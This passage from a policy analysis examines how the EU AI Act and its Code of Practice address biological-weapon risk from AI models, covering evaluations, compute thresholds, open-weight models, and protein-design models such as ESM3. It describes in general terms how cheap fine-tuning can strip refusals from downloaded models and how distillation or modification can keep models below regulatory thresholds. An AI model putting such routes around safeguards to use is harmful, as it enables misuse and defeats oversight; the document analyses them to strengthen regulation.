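After release, the provider has to monitor how people use the model and give some outside researchers free access for testing. If it discovers that someone tried and failed to make a pathogen with the model, that would probably count as a "near miss" under the Code. A near miss can require a new risk assessment, but the deadlines for reporting incidents apply to actual harm. Lawyers dispute what counts as a reportable incident.

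The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this condition because it limits outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices.

### Tests, baselines and thresholds

The Code leaves three decisions to the provider that can largely determine whether a model looks dangerous.

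The Code lists uplift studies as one example of a test, but a provider may use question sets and expert red-teaming instead. The choice matters because computer-based tests and the laboratory trial gave very different pictures of the mid-2025 models. The Code requires evidence that a test is a reasonable proxy for real-world behaviour, which should discourage providers from choosing whichever method gives the most convenient answer. But specialists still disagree about how well any of these tests predicts what an attacker could do.

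The provider also chooses the baseline it compares the model with. Claude Mythos 5.1's score on the Virology Capabilities Test is striking next to the expert average, but about the same as the scores of the two models before it. Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing a model with human experts or internet search helps show how much danger AI adds in total, while comparing it with existing models shows how much this release adds. A provider that always used its previous model as the baseline could report a series of negligible increases while the total kept growing.

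The third decision is the threshold at which risk becomes unacceptable. CSET notes that providers set this threshold themselves, but sees some protection in the requirement to define it in advance, so that they cannot simply move it when a release is due. This protection is limited because a provider may revise its framework as long as it records what changed and why, and keeps the framework at least state of the art. The AI Office would see the change and could object, but the Code contains no fixed threshold for judging it.

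The Code is more precise about theft. Every provider's security must protect against, among others, a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and established tools for cyberattacks. The Code has no equivalent description of a person trying to make a biological weapon, though it could have specified, for example, a biology graduate with a year, a modest budget and access to a basic laboratory. Providers would still have had to choose their tests, but they would all have been testing for the same attacker.

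The Code is even less specific about chemical weapons. It counts CBRN as a single risk, which appears to allow a provider to use one set of tiers for chemistry and biology, as Anthropic does. The requirement to test state-of-the-art methods "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk" does not set a minimum amount of chemistry testing, so a company could follow the procedure with evidence mostly about viruses.

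More detailed guidance is possible under the existing Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar checklist could help evaluators of biological risk.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 for Euronews at the start. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one relevant to weapons. Many of the other signatories are small companies without a systemic-risk model, so their signatures have little bearing on biological risk.

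Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. TechInformed noted in 2025 that no Chinese company had signed, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the September 2026 list of signatories. These absences matter because Meta and several Chinese companies have released capable models that anyone can download.

Providers that have not signed the Code have the same four duties under the Act. Article 55(2) requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to the law firm Bristows, the Commission states in its guidelines that it expects these providers to report their compliance measures to the AI Office. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because they signed.

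Signing the Code does not prove compliance, however, and the Code itself describes even adherence as inconclusive evidence. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume a company is obeying the law, for companies that follow European harmonised standards, although CSET describes the Code as offering it.

In practice, the Code is likely to influence how the Commission judges all providers, including those that haven't signed it. A non-signatory could use different tests and tiers, but if it did no biological testing, it would have to explain why a risk named in Recital 110 and assessed by its main competitors did not apply to its model. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the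 AI Office's first requests for information*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had explained how its safety work matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

### Proposals for comparable results

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the non-profit research group GovAI in October 2026, identifies three obstacles to oversight. First, providers used different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If they choose their own tests and baselines, the AI Office cannot easily tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. Second, providers concentrated on the standard version of a model and paid less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as trusted-access programmes, which can give vetted users looser safeguards. Third, there was limited visibility into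 how providers monitored and responded to biological risk before and after release.

Trusted access deserves attention because many users of a version like Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser biology safeguards, are likely to be trained scientists, who may be able to do more with a model's help than a beginner could. The Code covers such versions by requiring a Model Report to describe how safeguards and risks differ between versions of a model. Testing a model with few safeguards can show what a trusted user could get from it, but not whether the vetting would catch an impostor or whether anyone would notice an approved scientist misusing the model.

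GovAI makes nine recommendations and identifies five priorities:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access versions;
- establish procedures for monitoring biological risk after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents;
- report how well safeguards work against biological misuse, including when people try to defeat them;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

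The fourth recommendation would tighten the Code, which asks only for a "high-level description" of the safeguards required at each tier. The fifth would help the AI Office compare models, though a standard form would not establish how much uplift is too much. Providers could adopt some of the recommendations now, while others depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

GovAI had made more detailed proposals on safeguards in June. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. It makes seven recommendations, organised around four principles.

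Their first principle is comparability. Companies would test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, along with how easily users can bypass the safeguards. They would also report false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Without that figure, a filter that blocked every question about biology would get a perfect score. Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to block far fewer biology requests on Claude Fable 5 shows that over-blocking is a practical problem.

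Another principle is that companies should report separately on each major way they offer a model. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a single score would have hidden the difference between the early version without outer filters and the fully protected versions.

Under the remaining principles, companies would specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift grows within a tier, instead of waiting for the model to reach the next tier. They would also give vetted researchers access to more capable versions, with additional oversight wherever they relaxed restrictions. Sudarshan and Righetti sketch how to combine results like these into "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. They acknowledge that current tests mostly examine safeguards in the model itself and do not cover all the protections around it, such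 as access controls and monitoring.

### The Commission's own evaluations

The AI Office has hired outside specialists to help it assess systemic risks, so it does not have to rely entirely on what companies report. The tender, described in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procurement notice, has six parts, one of which covers CBRN risks. The contractors' tasks include modelling how harm could occur, proposing corresponding thresholds and building tests that only the Commission can see. They will also produce a reference procedure and a reporting template, and can carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

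FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the CBRN contract. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work began in 2026 and is due to last three years. SecureBio (2026) will supply existing biological tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones to fill gaps. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the Commission has a baseline for the models' scores.

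This contract addresses much of what the Code leaves open. Private tests are particularly useful because companies cannot train their models on the questions. The new tests may matter more than the Virology Capabilities Test, which has become too easy for leading models. But the contractor's thresholds are meant to guide the Commission's evaluations and do not bind providers. The Commission could cite them when arguing that a provider's own limit was too lax, and the provider could dispute them.

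The field is also so small that some organisations have several roles. GovAI recommends standard reporting of biological uplift and is a subcontractor on a project that will produce reporting procedures. SecureBio tests models before their release and is now helping the AI Office evaluate them. This overlap makes it more important for the Commission to publish its reasoning where security allows. It does not invalidate the organisations' advice, and equally qualified people with no such connections would be difficult to find.

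### Is the coverage only "generic"?

Article 55 of the AI Act applies the same duties to every systemic risk, which supports some critics' argument that the Act gives biological weapons only generic coverage. The wider framework is more specific. Recital 110 mentions CBRN risks, the Code makes them one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, and the Commission is paying for specialised tests. A signatory that released such a model without considering biological weapons would break its commitments.

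The criticism is stronger on how providers must deal with the risk, where the main problem is vagueness. Apart from its definition of CBRN risk, the Code uses largely the same procedure for a biological weapon as for a cyberattack or mass manipulation. It does not specify biological tests, a common baseline or the amount of help that would make a release unacceptable. The Code is also voluntary, and no binding EU text sets that limit.

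A numerical limit would be hard to apply. Suppose the law prohibited any model that doubled a beginner's chance of success on a typical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the mid-2025 models was about 1.4 times the success rate without AI, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial results could not establish whether those models were over the limit. The models would therefore be prohibited if providers had to prove that they were below the limit, but allowed if the Commission had to prove that they were above it.

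The burden of proof may therefore matter as much as the numerical threshold. The Code's recitals recognise the precautionary principle, under which incomplete evidence is not a reason to ignore a serious risk, but they do not specify how much doubt should stop a release. A binding threshold in words could be more workable for now than a numerical one. It might prohibit providers from releasing a model without strong safeguards unless they can rule out that it would give significant help to people with basic scientific training. The Commission and providers would still disagree about what counts as "significant", but providers could no longer each choose their own threshold.

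## Which general-purpose models escape the strictest duties?

Chapter V does not require providers of general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class to find out whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A capable model can fall outside the class because it took little computation to train, newer models have overtaken it, or someone other than the original developer altered it. The consequences are worst when anyone can download the model, because nobody can then withdraw it.

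### What the compute threshold can miss

A provider can apply a compute threshold before the model exists. Providers book computers for large training runs well in advance, so they can estimate the total compute, and they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission's own *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The guidelines are non-binding and explain how the Commission will interpret and enforce the Act.

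The proxy gets worse as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. When b rises, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

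At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP needs a thirty-sixth as much two years later:

10^25 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

About seven months later, the figure drops below 10^23, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.

The factor of six is a rough central estimate. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the two-year figure could be anywhere from 10^25 down to 4 × 10^21. They estimated k from only three families of Meta's Llama models and assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale of training. Their benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed for a given level of biological ability may be falling faster or more slowly than they estimate.

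Anthropic's recent disclosures also suggest that compute is a poor guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company trains its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan argues that the amount of compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do.

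Part of the reason is that developers now gain a great deal from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the initial stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The Act's total includes computation from reinforcement learning, but a FLOP used there may add much more or much less capability than one used in the initial stage.

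However, Kaplan's figure of 10^26 is ten times the EU threshold, so the disclosure does not show that any Claude model escapes the Act. It is a bigger problem for laws that start at 10^26. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, and McCandlish expects that level to cover more Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Because the disclosure covers only "most" models, the company's strongest may also have used more than 10^26, as a commenter pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

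For now, the EU's presumption probably covers the most capable models. It is more likely to miss models that use less training compute to match what the leading models could do a year or two ago.

The rules for counting compute create another way to stay below the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the guidelines, the developer counts the computation used to train the small model and to generate any private training data for it, but not the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose training the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating its answers took 10^24, and training the small model on them took 2 × 10^24. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model far above it. The Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the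 original model, which may cover a company's own distilled models but would not cover models distilled by a competitor.

### A test that moves with the frontier

The legal test behind the presumption compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects the required level of capability to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve".

The level of the most advanced models is rising quickly. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a related index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The guidelines do not specify how far behind a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within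 about 0.2 units of each other. If the cut-off were 0.2 units, a model at the frontier would drop out of the group in less than five months without losing any ability.

A model's biological danger doesn't fade as newer models overtake it. A model that outscored 94% of expert virologists in 2025 would do just as well against them today, even though it would now be well behind the leading models. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known weapons, reflects this because a model that meets it still does so after a competitor releases something better.

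Suppose a company trains a new model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is as good at virology as the best models of 2025. The company has to notify the Commission, but it can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The easiest way would be to submit benchmark results showing that the model is not among the most advanced, and this could succeed even if the company never addresses the model's virology capabilities. The Commission accepts this type of argument because, under the Act's definitions, only high-impact capabilities can create systemic risk. It also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, and 1.5 × 10^25 is not far above it.

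There are some protections. The company has to provide the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission treats a model as posing a risk even when safeguards reduce that risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines also don't automatically remove a model that is already in the class. The moving test is therefore more likely to exempt new models with old abilities than models the Commission already supervises.

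In the legal analysis *Regulating Uncertainty*, Samuel Carey (2025) calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive because it defines advanced models by reference to other advanced models. Carey argues that the Act's thresholds are forward-looking in form but based on past models, which makes systemic risk a "continuously shifting category". A company planning its next model cannot be sure where the threshold will be when the model is finished. Carey also notes that developers can make a model more capable by letting it run for longer when answering, which doesn't add to its training compute.

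The Act lets a model below 10^25 FLOP qualify as a systemic-risk model on its capabilities, and its provider then owes the full duties at once. Carey therefore goes too far in saying that the threshold wrongly assumes such models have no potential for systemic risk. But Carey has a point in practice, because according to the guidelines, providers currently have to notify the Commission only if their model passes the compute threshold or they modify a systemic-risk model heavily enough. The provider of a small model that matched the most capable ones would have to recognise for itself that the duties applied, and the Commission might not hear about it.

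The moving test has a reasonable purpose. The most advanced models are the most likely to have dangers nobody has seen before, and a fixed level of general ability would eventually cover almost every model on the market. An older model also adds little danger if everyone can get the same help from a better one. But in biology, the better models often come with refusals, filters and vetting, so a weaker model without those protections could be more useful to an attacker.

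### Open weights and the open-source exemption

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The Act gives such models only a limited exemption from its duties, and the exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model outside the systemic-risk class | Open-source model in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
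| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| An authorised representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Article 55: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have open weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require large users to obtain separate permission. The provider also cannot charge for access, and it must publish information about the model's architecture and use. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, though these are unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to build a weapon.

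Article 55 does not apply to closed models outside the class either, so the exemption does not remove any duty to test for biological risk. But an exempt provider does not have to prepare the technical documentation, which would include evaluation results that could alert the AI Office to a small model with unusual biological ability. The Commission can request information, but it first needs a reason to do so.

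The law sets strict duties for open-weight models in the class, even if the provider has not signed the Code of Practice, but many of the usual safeguards work only when the provider runs the model itself. Real-time filters, account checks and user monitoring no longer apply when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computer. The remaining safeguards are the model's training to refuse, which a user can try to undo with further training, and any steps the developer took to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

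When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused some dangerous requests, OpenAI could replace that version. If someone finds a similar weakness in an open-weight model after release, its developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old version can keep using it.

The Commission's power to recall a model has the same limit. The Commission can make a provider stop offering the weights, but it cannot delete copies that others already have. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act*, a think-tank analysis written after the Council approved the law in May 2024, made this point about stolen models, whose thieves can strip out the safeguards. The same is true of models whose weights are released deliberately.

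It is harder to judge how much biological help the leading open-weight models of 2026 can give, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the same companies publish the most detailed system cards. If today's open-weight models match the closed models of mid-2025, that trial is the best available guide, and it found at most modest help for beginners. It did not test trained biologists or models retrained for biological work. A test of an open-weight model should cover both, because a refusal rate measured on the original release is weak evidence of what a determined user could get from it.

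### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Once the weights are public, other people can modify them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification meets this test only if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

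Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. To reach one-third of the original compute, a modifier who keeps the model the same size would therefore need about a third of the original data, or about 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model trained on 15 trillion. A modifier who trained that model on 15 million tokens of dangerous questions and helpful answers to weaken its refusals would use about a millionth of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third level and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

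A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In the example above, that limit is a third of the one for a modifier who knows the original figure.

On a literal reading of the guidelines, a model can also exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without any company having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute.

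The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so takes little compute. This argument might work against a company that sells an "uncensored" version of a leading model, but it would do little about an anonymous hobbyist who uploads one and nothing about an attacker who modifies a private copy without placing it on the market.

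Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the original provider. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap attempts to remove refusals, and consider them before releasing the weights. Article 55 requires this assessment for systemic-risk models, but the Act does not require anyone to make it for other general-purpose models.

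### Would a lower threshold help?

Lowering the threshold to keep pace with a sixfold annual improvement in training efficiency would bring it to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. The class would then include a large share of all general-purpose models. Carey counts around 25 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and reports that 63 had reached 10^24 by December 2024. Many of the additional models would be of little use to anyone making a weapon, yet their providers would have to conduct adversarial testing, report incidents and maintain strong security. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones.

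Many of those providers could also argue that their models lack high-impact capabilities, because a lower threshold would change which models the law presumes to have them but not how it defines them. The provider of a model with the abilities of two years ago could still show that the model was not among the most advanced, and the Commission would have to spend time on each case. The Centre for Future Generations called the compute threshold imperfect but "the best currently available". That is fair if the threshold is a first filter for the largest models, but it is a poor way to find smaller ones that are dangerous in biology.

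Designation is better suited to that task because the Commission can select one worrying model without covering harmless ones of the same size. Because the test for designation uses the word "impact", the Commission may be able to argue that a weaker model qualifies if it has serious biological abilities and no effective safeguards. A provider could contest this, since the Act's definition of systemic risk still refers to high-impact capabilities.

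Designation may also come too late. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, even a late designation can lead to better filters or restricted access. But the provider of an open-weight model below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission before release, so the Commission may learn of the danger only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

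## Are AI models built for biology covered?

An AI model trained on proteins or DNA may not count as general-purpose. If it doesn't, its provider has none of the duties in Chapter V, not even the basic ones on documentation. The Act's text is open to interpretation on this point, but the Commission's guidelines lean towards excluding such models. The best-known test case, a protein model called ESM3, is harder to classify as general-purpose than advocates of regulating it suggest.

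### What a biological model does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the protein folds and what it does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, so a model can learn from proteins much as a language model learns from sentences.

The American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in June 2024. Hayes, Rao and colleagues describe how they built it in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). They represented each protein by its sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and converted all three into tokens. They then hid a random share of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the rest. To design a protein, a user specifies the features they want, such as the positions of a few atoms and a keyword for the function, and the model fills in the rest in the same way.

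The team tested this on green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists use as a marker inside cells. They made 96 of the model's designs in the laboratory. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement, reports that several glowed, including one that was unlike any known protein but about 50 times dimmer than natural ones. Starting from that dim protein, the model produced another 96 designs, and the best was about as bright as natural ones. Its sequence matched that of its closest known relative at only 58% of positions.

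A chatbot can explain an experiment to a student, whereas ESM3 gave specialists the design for a working new protein, which they still had to make and test. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by GovAI, notes that public concern has centred on chatbots helping novices, and argues that biological tools may pose greater risks and will probably need a different policy response. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, writes that chatbots may help more people succeed at an attack, while biological models could increase the maximum harm, for example by helping an expert work out how to make a disease more transmissible.

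The chatbot trials by Hong, Zhang and their colleagues measured how well people completed a task. A design tool could make attacks more harmful on average without raising an attacker's chance of success. It could even lower that chance, since a new and untested agent may well fail. If expected harm is the probability of success multiplied by the damage, a hypothetical tool that halved the probability but made the damage ten times as great would multiply the expected harm by five. In a trial that counted only how many beginners finished, that tool would appear to make people less dangerous.

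In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgements subjective, and based them on the model's documentation without doing experiments. Their assessment is therefore better read as a list of things to test than as evidence that ESM3 would help an attacker.

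### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

One of the criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act covers the types of input and output a model handles, and gives "biological sequences" as an example. Legislators evidently thought that a model's ability to handle DNA or proteins could matter to systemic risk. But the criterion does not apply to biological models that are not general-purpose.

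Hopkins treats the entry as a sign that the Act was meant to cover biological models. That is plausible, but legislators may instead have been thinking of general models that also handle biology, such as a chatbot that accepts a DNA sequence as input. The entry would serve a purpose in either case, so it cannot settle whether a model that handles only biology is general-purpose.

The European Commission's guidelines come closer to an answer. Under paragraph 17, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. Under paragraph 20, a model that meets this criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that fails it can still qualify if, "exceptionally", it shows significant generality and does a wide range of distinct tasks well. The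 Commission's *General FAQ* also calls the criterion "not an absolute rule".

None of the worked examples in the guidelines is a biological model. The closest are models trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to play chess or to simulate weather or physical systems. The Commission places these outside the definition if they can do only a narrow set of tasks. Qureshi and colleagues consider ESM3 closely comparable to these models, and a cautious lawyer would probably agree. But the comparison depends on whether ESM3's tasks are also narrow, which is the point in dispute.

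An earlier draft of the guidelines offered a clearer basis for covering biological models. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed that models unable to generate text or images could count as general-purpose if they were comparably general and capable. Its only example was a speech model, and the final guidelines covered speech by adding audio to the criterion. They dropped the draft's sentence about other kinds of model, leaving the exception in paragraph 20 as the way such models could be covered.

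Specialists have read the law differently. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI as including biological design tools. According to Qureshi and colleagues, a January 2025 report on biological tools and the Act from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the Act does not easily accommodate specialist models. The uncertainty predates the guidelines, which appeared six months after that report.

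### Does a protein model generate language?

Hopkins suggests that the Commission could solve the problem by confirming that "language" includes the language of proteins. Paragraph 17 does not specify human language. Developers routinely describe these models as language models, and ESM3's output can be a string of letters. The guidelines also count computer code as text, so "language" already covers more than ordinary speech and writing.

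The Commission's reason for the criterion makes this reading difficult. According to paragraph 19, models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Hopkins replies that ESM3 does all of this in protein language, but that uses "communicate" very loosely. A person can use English to ask a chatbot about tax, poetry or boiler repair, and can use code to build software for almost any purpose, whereas a protein sequence specifies a protein. If any ordered set of symbols with rules counted as language, chess notation would too, and the Commission uses a chess model as an example of something that does not meet the criterion.

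Qureshi and colleagues also conclude that "language" in the guidelines means human language, but they overstate how far ESM3 is from it. They write that the model receives no human-language input at any stage, although users can prompt it with keywords that describe a protein's function. Hayes and colleagues trained it with a vocabulary of 68,103 such keywords, which it can also predict. Choosing from a fixed list of labels is very different from writing a sentence, so this probably doesn't change the legal answer. It does suggest that the criterion will become harder to apply as developers combine protein models with ordinary language models. A combined model that could discuss its designs in English would generate language on any reading. If its training compute and range of tasks also made it general-purpose, the entry on biological sequences in Annex XIII would then apply to it directly.

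### Is one field of science general enough?

The other route is the exception in paragraph 20, which depends on what "significant generality" means. The Act does not define the term or specify whether a model can have it within a single field.

ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict the structure of a given sequence, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, label a protein's likely functions and improve a design over several rounds. Biologists see these as distinct tasks, and separate programs used to do them, but someone comparing ESM3 with a chatbot would see them all as work on proteins. Under the guidelines, image generators can count as general-purpose models despite their narrower range, because flexible output can serve many different ends. A similar argument could be made for ESM3, since protein design serves medicine, industry and basic research.

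Recital 98 offers more direct support. It indicates that a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision, a method in which the correct answers come from the training data itself. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and predicting hidden tokens is a standard form of self-supervision. Qureshi and colleagues think this could allow ESM3 to be covered. But the recital does not define "a large amount of data", as the AI Office acknowledged in its consultation, and the Commission does not treat size alone as decisive. Its examples of models that may be too narrow all took 10^24 FLOP to train.

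Hopkins also argues that biological models work especially well in combination. One might produce a viral genome, and another might estimate how dangerous the virus would be. This is a good reason to worry about narrow models, but a weaker reason to call them general, because Article 3(63) treats generality and the ability to be built into other systems as separate requirements. A model that does only one job can meet the second.

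Qureshi and colleagues believe the same gap could affect AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and RFdiffusion, which designs them. Even if the Commission accepted generality within biology, a test based on range might include ESM3 but exclude these two models, which do fewer kinds of task. However, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that attackers could use them at several steps in developing a weapon. If that description is right, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes these tools because of their narrow range, which has little to do with how much harm they could do.

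### The arithmetic of ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it and run it without supervision. They report that training it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. If that figure were correct, language and generality would be the only obstacles to treating it as a general-purpose model.

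The figure is for a different version of ESM3. Hayes and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest model, which has about 98 billion parameters, and far lower totals for the others.

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (FLOP) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | About 80 billion in one run, 320 billion in another | 6.72 × 10^20 and 2.7 × 10^21 | An open version can be downloaded |
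| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | Through the developer's servers |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Through the developer's servers |

The guidelines include a standard approximation that makes these totals easy to check. Training compute, C, is about six times the number of parameters, P, multiplied by the number of tokens processed, D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

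For the large model, this gives 6 × (98.5 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^12), or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the published figure of 1.07 × 10^24. For the longer of the two small runs, it gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (320 × 10^9), or about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would have had to process about 127 trillion tokens to reach the published figure for the large model. The ESM3 dataset contains 771 billion unique tokens, and a single pass through them would have taken the small model only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

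The small model is well below the 10^23 threshold on any of these estimates. The longer run used about 1/37 of the threshold, and even a full pass through the dataset would have used about 1/15. The medium model used about a quarter.

This correction strengthens Qureshi and colleagues' conclusion that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, but it weakens one of their remedies. They propose that the Commission drop or loosen the language requirement in its guidelines. That would help with the large model, which passes the compute threshold and fails only the language requirement. The open model fails both, so it would stay uncovered unless the Commission also lowered the threshold or relied on the exception for unusually general models. Their argument from Recital 98 also loses some force. The open model has more than a billion parameters, but the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as typical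 of models of about that size trained on large amounts of data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 12 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, and the longer training run of ESM3's small model used 320 billion.

Hopkins avoids the problem by using the large version of ESM3, the one that passes the compute test, as the example. But that version runs on the developer's servers behind safety filters, so the developer can still control it, whereas much of the concern about biological models is about those that anyone can download.

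That won't be true of every biological model. Hopkins lists Evo 2, which works with DNA, and OpenFold 3 among those released openly, and notes that some biological models exceed 10^23 FLOP. An open model above that level would meet the compute condition, so changing the language criterion alone could make a real difference.

Even a lower threshold designed for biology might still miss small models. In 2023, an executive order by President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26, as NTI describes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its threshold would have covered the large ESM3 model without any debate about generality or language, but not the open ESM3 model.

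### From general-purpose to systemic risk

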